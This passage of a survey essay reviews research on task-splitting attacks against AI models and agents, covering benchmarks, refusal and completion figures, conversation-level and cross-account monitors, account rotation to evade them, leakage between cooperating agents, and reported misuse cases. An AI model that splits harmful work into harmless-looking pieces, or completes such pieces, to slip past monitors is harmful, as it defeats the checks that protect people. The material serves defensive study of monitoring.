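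In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2025, first released in 2024), Glukhov, Han and colleagues described the same weakness as an inference problem. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can ask about related matters and deduce the rest, so refusing the direct question doesn't protect the information. They concluded that developers should assess how far a model's answers help someone infer dangerous knowledge, instead of checking each answer for danger. They also warned that a proper defence will always make a model less useful to honest users, because the same facts have both harmless and harmful uses. Database designers faced the same conflict over individual telephone numbers and army units.

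### How much splitting changes what agents do

With AI agents, the pieces of a task can be actions as well as questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) introduced DecompBench, a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks such as financial crime, data theft and tampering with audit records. The tasks take place in a test environment with working databases, file storage and messaging. Each task is built from steps that are harmless alone, whereas earlier benchmarks split existing harmful tasks into pieces that often still looked harmful.

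The researchers gave each task to seven agents in two forms, as a single request and as a series of three to nine smaller ones. In the second form, they cleared the conversation after every request to imitate an attacker who uses a different account each time. Only the agent's changes to files and databases carried over from one request to the next. The table gives percentages of tasks.

| | Whole task | Split task |
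|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88.3 to 96.4 | 5.5 to 16.6 |
| Fully completed, six agents | at most 2.8 | 42.7 to 68.3 |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 |
| Fully completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7 | 32.0 |

In the refusal figures, a split task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its requests, so a per-request check has several chances to flag a task. Three safety models each judged about 97 per cent of the individual requests harmless. Tasks averaged six requests, so if flags occur independently, a checker that flags 3 per cent of requests would flag at least one request in about 17 per cent of tasks. The agents' refusal rates were at or below 17 per cent.

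When agents failed to finish a split task, it was usually because they made a mistake in using the software. Refusals explained at most about a third of the failures. The stronger agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed fewer of the tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Kothamasu and colleagues read the transcripts and attributed this to overthinking rather than caution.

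A control test shows why an attacker would still use a well-guarded model. A small version of Llama with its safety training removed didn't refuse any of the whole tasks, but it completed none of them.

### Monitors that read the whole conversation

If all the requests arrive in one conversation, a monitor can assess them together. Chen Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, tested this on 4,634 tasks covering questions, image generation and work by agents. Without a monitor, split versions of the tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87 per cent of the time on average. Their monitor, a small language model with carefully written instructions, checks after each request whether the whole conversation so far is heading towards something harmful.

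The best version of the monitor defended successfully in 93 per cent of cases, more than the larger reasoning model o3-mini and the specialised safety model Llama Guard 4. It also cut costs by 90 per cent and delays by half. It remained effective when the attacks included unrelated requests and when an automated attacker tried to evade it. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues called the problem "surprisingly easy" for such monitors.

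An earlier study, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, had much less encouraging results when it tested ordinary language models as monitors on 50 agent tasks. The best monitor distinguished malicious from harmless intentions up to 86 per cent of the time, but its accuracy fell sharply when the sequence also contained unrelated work. Simple changes to the instructions, combining several monitors and using a more capable model didn't reliably help. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. The later result rests on far more tasks, but it depends on careful wording of the monitor's instructions, which the earlier study suggests is hard to get right.

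A monitor's usefulness also depends on how often it flags honest users. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is an attack, and a monitor catches 93 per cent of attacks but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other conversations. It would then flag about eleven honest conversations for every attack it caught. A company might accept that if a flag leads to a closer check by another model, but not if it closes the user's account.

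Reading the whole conversation also does nothing about the attack in DecompBench, where every request starts a new one.

### One record for each user

The next step is to keep a record for each user across conversations. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, built a test for such defences. From 4,800 machine-written questions, they kept those that strong models could answer, well-guarded models refused and weak models got wrong. This left 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. When asked the biology questions directly, GPT-5 refused nearly all of them and answered 1.3 per cent correctly. When a weak model split the questions and assembled GPT-5's replies, 50.6 per cent of the answers were correct. On comparable questions that a model was willing to answer, splitting made the results worse, so the gain came from avoiding refusals.

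Llama Guard 3, a safety model that classified each request separately, did little better than chance on the split questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how often it rated a randomly chosen harmful request as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. It scored 0.60, where guessing would score 0.5, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

They then gave the defender a memory that stores each user's 30 most suspicious requests out of as many as 400. A language model reads these requests together to decide whether the user is misusing the service. Storing the most suspicious requests preserves early evidence that would be lost if the system kept only the latest ones. With this list, a larger model, Llama 3 70B, improved its score from 0.71 to 0.86. The specially trained safety model improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the list's benefit depended on how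 well the model could reason about it.

Even with this memory, false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's activity. The tests also used simulated users and stored all of each user's requests under one name. Query auditors similarly assumed that each database user's queries would appear under one name. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could rotate between accounts. But they noted that each new account takes effort and may require a new payment method, and that frequent switching may look unusual.

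### One record for many accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, drops the assumption that each attacker has one account. The researchers first built a test attack in which a coordinating model is given the full objective and hands small jobs to other agents, each of which appears to belong to a separate user. The coordinating model solved no difficult cybersecurity competition exercises alone, but it solved 37 to 40 per cent of them by directing stronger agents that weren't told what they were working on. At a low rate of false alarms, a standard monitor caught this attack about a fifth as often as an attack that kept all its steps in a single conversation.

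Comparing every new conversation with all earlier ones would be too slow for a service with millions of users, so their monitor narrows the search:

- A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score.
- The system converts the conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses this to match it to a group of similar conversations from any account.
- Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations.
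- If a new request scores highly, or a group has collected enough moderately suspicious material from different sessions, a language model reads the relevant conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

About 99 per cent of requests never reach the last step, so most users notice almost no delay.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid the attacks in recorded traffic from ordinary programming and web tasks. With ten honest conversations for every attacking one, the linked monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks and refused something in 2.4 to 3.1 per cent of honest conversations. A standard monitor caught 75 per cent with a similar rate of false alarms. At a hundred to one, the linked monitor caught 66 per cent and the standard one 55 per cent, with each wrongly interrupting about 1.5 per cent of honest conversations. The linked monitor also stopped attacks up to about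 30 per cent earlier.

The improvement is moderate. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so the standard monitor had many chances to detect one badly disguised piece. The linked monitor's advantage shrank as honest traffic grew, and a large service probably has far more than a hundred honest conversations for each attacking one. At the same false-alarm rate, the linked monitor would interrupt nearly 15,000 honest conversations per million.

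Six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of it. They made more than 100,000 attempts from 1,159 user accounts. Their successes led to changes in how the system groups conversations and which ones it keeps. The record also helped against ordinary attempts to get a model to break its rules, because people tend to try variations of the same trick from one account after another. The monitor flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues still concluded that someone who puts enough effort into disguising the pieces can hide an attack.

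To save space and time, each group keeps its most suspicious conversations, so the design can miss a perfectly split task, in which no single conversation is suspicious. More computing power won't remove this weakness. The method works because real attempts are imperfect and pieces of one task tend to resemble each other.

### Agents that each hold a harmless piece

So far, one person has divided a task among several records. In many organisations the information is already divided, as in the example of the name list and the salary list, because different agents work with different data. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) studies what happens when someone questions such agents in turn. In its main example, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another has the purchases made under each customer number, and a third has insurance claims. None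 of them holds anything very private, but someone who combines their answers can learn that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition has been buying heart-monitoring equipment.

The 119 test scenarios pair sensitive combinations with harmless ones, such as finding duplicate claims, so agents that refused every question would fail half the test. The attacker, an AI agent using Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for what to ask, so the tests measured only whether the other agents would give the information away.

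The table shows results for two of the three models used as the defending agents. "Protected" is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed to learn the secret, and "completed" is the percentage of harmless scenarios that succeeded.

| What each defending agent does | Qwen3-32B: protected | Qwen3-32B: completed | GPT-5: protected | GPT-5: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only its own data | 31.1 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 63.6 |
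| Also knows which combinations are sensitive | 35.8 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 64.4 |
| Also considers past questions | 29.8 | 64.4 | 92.1 | 64.0 |
| Also estimates what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8 | 57.1 | 94.2 | 61.6 |
| Decides several times and refuses if any decision is to refuse | 97.1 | 57.4 | 81.1 | 65.6 |
| Shares its history with the others, any of which can refuse | 86.5 | 70.2 | 88.0 | 66.3 |

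A history of past questions made a large difference to GPT-5 but none to Qwen3-32B, which apparently didn't infer what the questions added up to. When Patil and colleagues made Qwen estimate the questioner's knowledge and intentions, it protected far more secrets but also refused more harmless requests.

When the agents pooled their histories, Qwen completed 70 per cent of the harmless tasks, compared with 57 per cent under the other two strong defences. An agent that can see what the others have revealed has less need to refuse on suspicion. GPT-5 gained little from pooling. Its results for the last four defences are close, and there were too few scenarios to read much into their order. The attacker followed a prepared plan, so the tests don't show how well the defences would work against someone who adapted to them.

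If a company gives each agent a strict limit on what it may reveal, instead of sharing histories, a chain of agents can still leak much more than one would expect from the separate limits. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) shows this for chains in which each agent uses the output of the one before. The limits apply to mutual information, which measures how much an agent's output reveals about the secret it holds.

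Two reports can each reveal nothing about a secret on their own but reveal it completely together. Suppose the secret is a single yes or no. One agent tosses a coin and reports the result. A second agent repeats that result if the secret is yes and reports the opposite if it is no. Each report alone is equally likely to be heads or tails whatever the secret is, but anyone who sees both can learn the secret by checking whether they match. Differential privacy avoids this problem because its composition theorem requires each answer to be safe even for someone who has seen all the earlier ones, and the second agent's report is not safe for someone who has seen the first.

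*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) cites a study that found more leakage as chains of agents grew longer and as agents colluded. The paper also points out that existing defences don't base their decisions on who will receive a piece of information. A customer's name may be harmless when sent to the delivery agent but not when sent to an agent that already has the purchase history. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, says that controls on single steps do the least to address leaks that come from combining information.

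If one company runs all the agents, it can record their actions together, as FORGE does, or stop them from passing data to each other, as the Chinese Wall does with analysts. Neither method works once the information has left the system.

### Evidence of real misuse

The clearest published case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. As Brown, Bhargav and colleagues describe it, the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets. Their software divided the operation into small tasks that looked like innocent or defensive security work. Anthropic discovered the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions, then banned the accounts involved. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues noted that Anthropic didn't say how the activity was spread across identities. The case shows that attackers split tasks between sessions and that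 a provider can link those sessions, but it doesn't show that the attackers evaded monitoring based on each account's history.

OpenAI reported another case in February 2025, in which people used its models at every stage of applying for jobs under false identities. Asking for help with a cover letter or interview preparation is ordinary, and the fraud becomes apparent only by looking at the applications together.

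Researchers also often cite the man who exploded a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT several separate factual questions. Their accounts don't show that he was trying to avoid a monitor, and he may just have asked what he wanted to know. The case is better evidence that harmless-looking questions can help with a violent plan than that people deliberately split their requests.

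These reports can't show how common task splitting is, because they come mostly from the companies whose services the attackers used and cover only the cases someone noticed. A company that checks each conversation separately would rarely notice a split task.

### The cost of a wider record

Each remedy in this section widens the record, from a single request to a conversation, then an account, then all accounts. A monitor that links accounts has to analyse everyone's requests, compare them with strangers' requests, and keep some of them. People tell AI models about their health, work and relationships, so a provider's store of conversations is far more sensitive as a collection than most of the items in it. A provider that keeps such a record to prevent one aggregation problem creates another, because anyone who breaks into the store or misuses access to it gets the whole collection.

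A provider can reduce this risk by keeping less data. The monitor that links accounts mostly needs a summary of each group and a limited number of suspicious conversations. But shorter records make it easier to spread an attack over time, just as restarting the bank's total every business day makes it easier to spread transactions over several days.

Linking works better if users can't easily open new accounts. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggested that providers might require stronger proof of identity or payment, perhaps relying on banks' existing customer checks. That would hinder attackers, but it would end anonymous use for people with good reasons for it and attach a verified name to the most sensitive conversations. It also wouldn't stop people from working together under their real names.

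No single provider can solve the problem of combinations across companies. To detect an attack like the one Jones and colleagues tested, competing companies would have to share information about their users' conversations, and they would still have no information from a model running on the attacker's own computer. Banking law has the same gap, because it requires a bank to add up only the transactions made at that bank.

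The size of the burden is still open to dispute in banking. According to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026), the Treasury was considering in September whether to raise its reporting thresholds and take into account how long a bank has known a customer. AI providers could similarly monitor new accounts more closely than old ones. This would make throwaway accounts less useful to attackers, but it would also treat every honest new user with suspicion at first.
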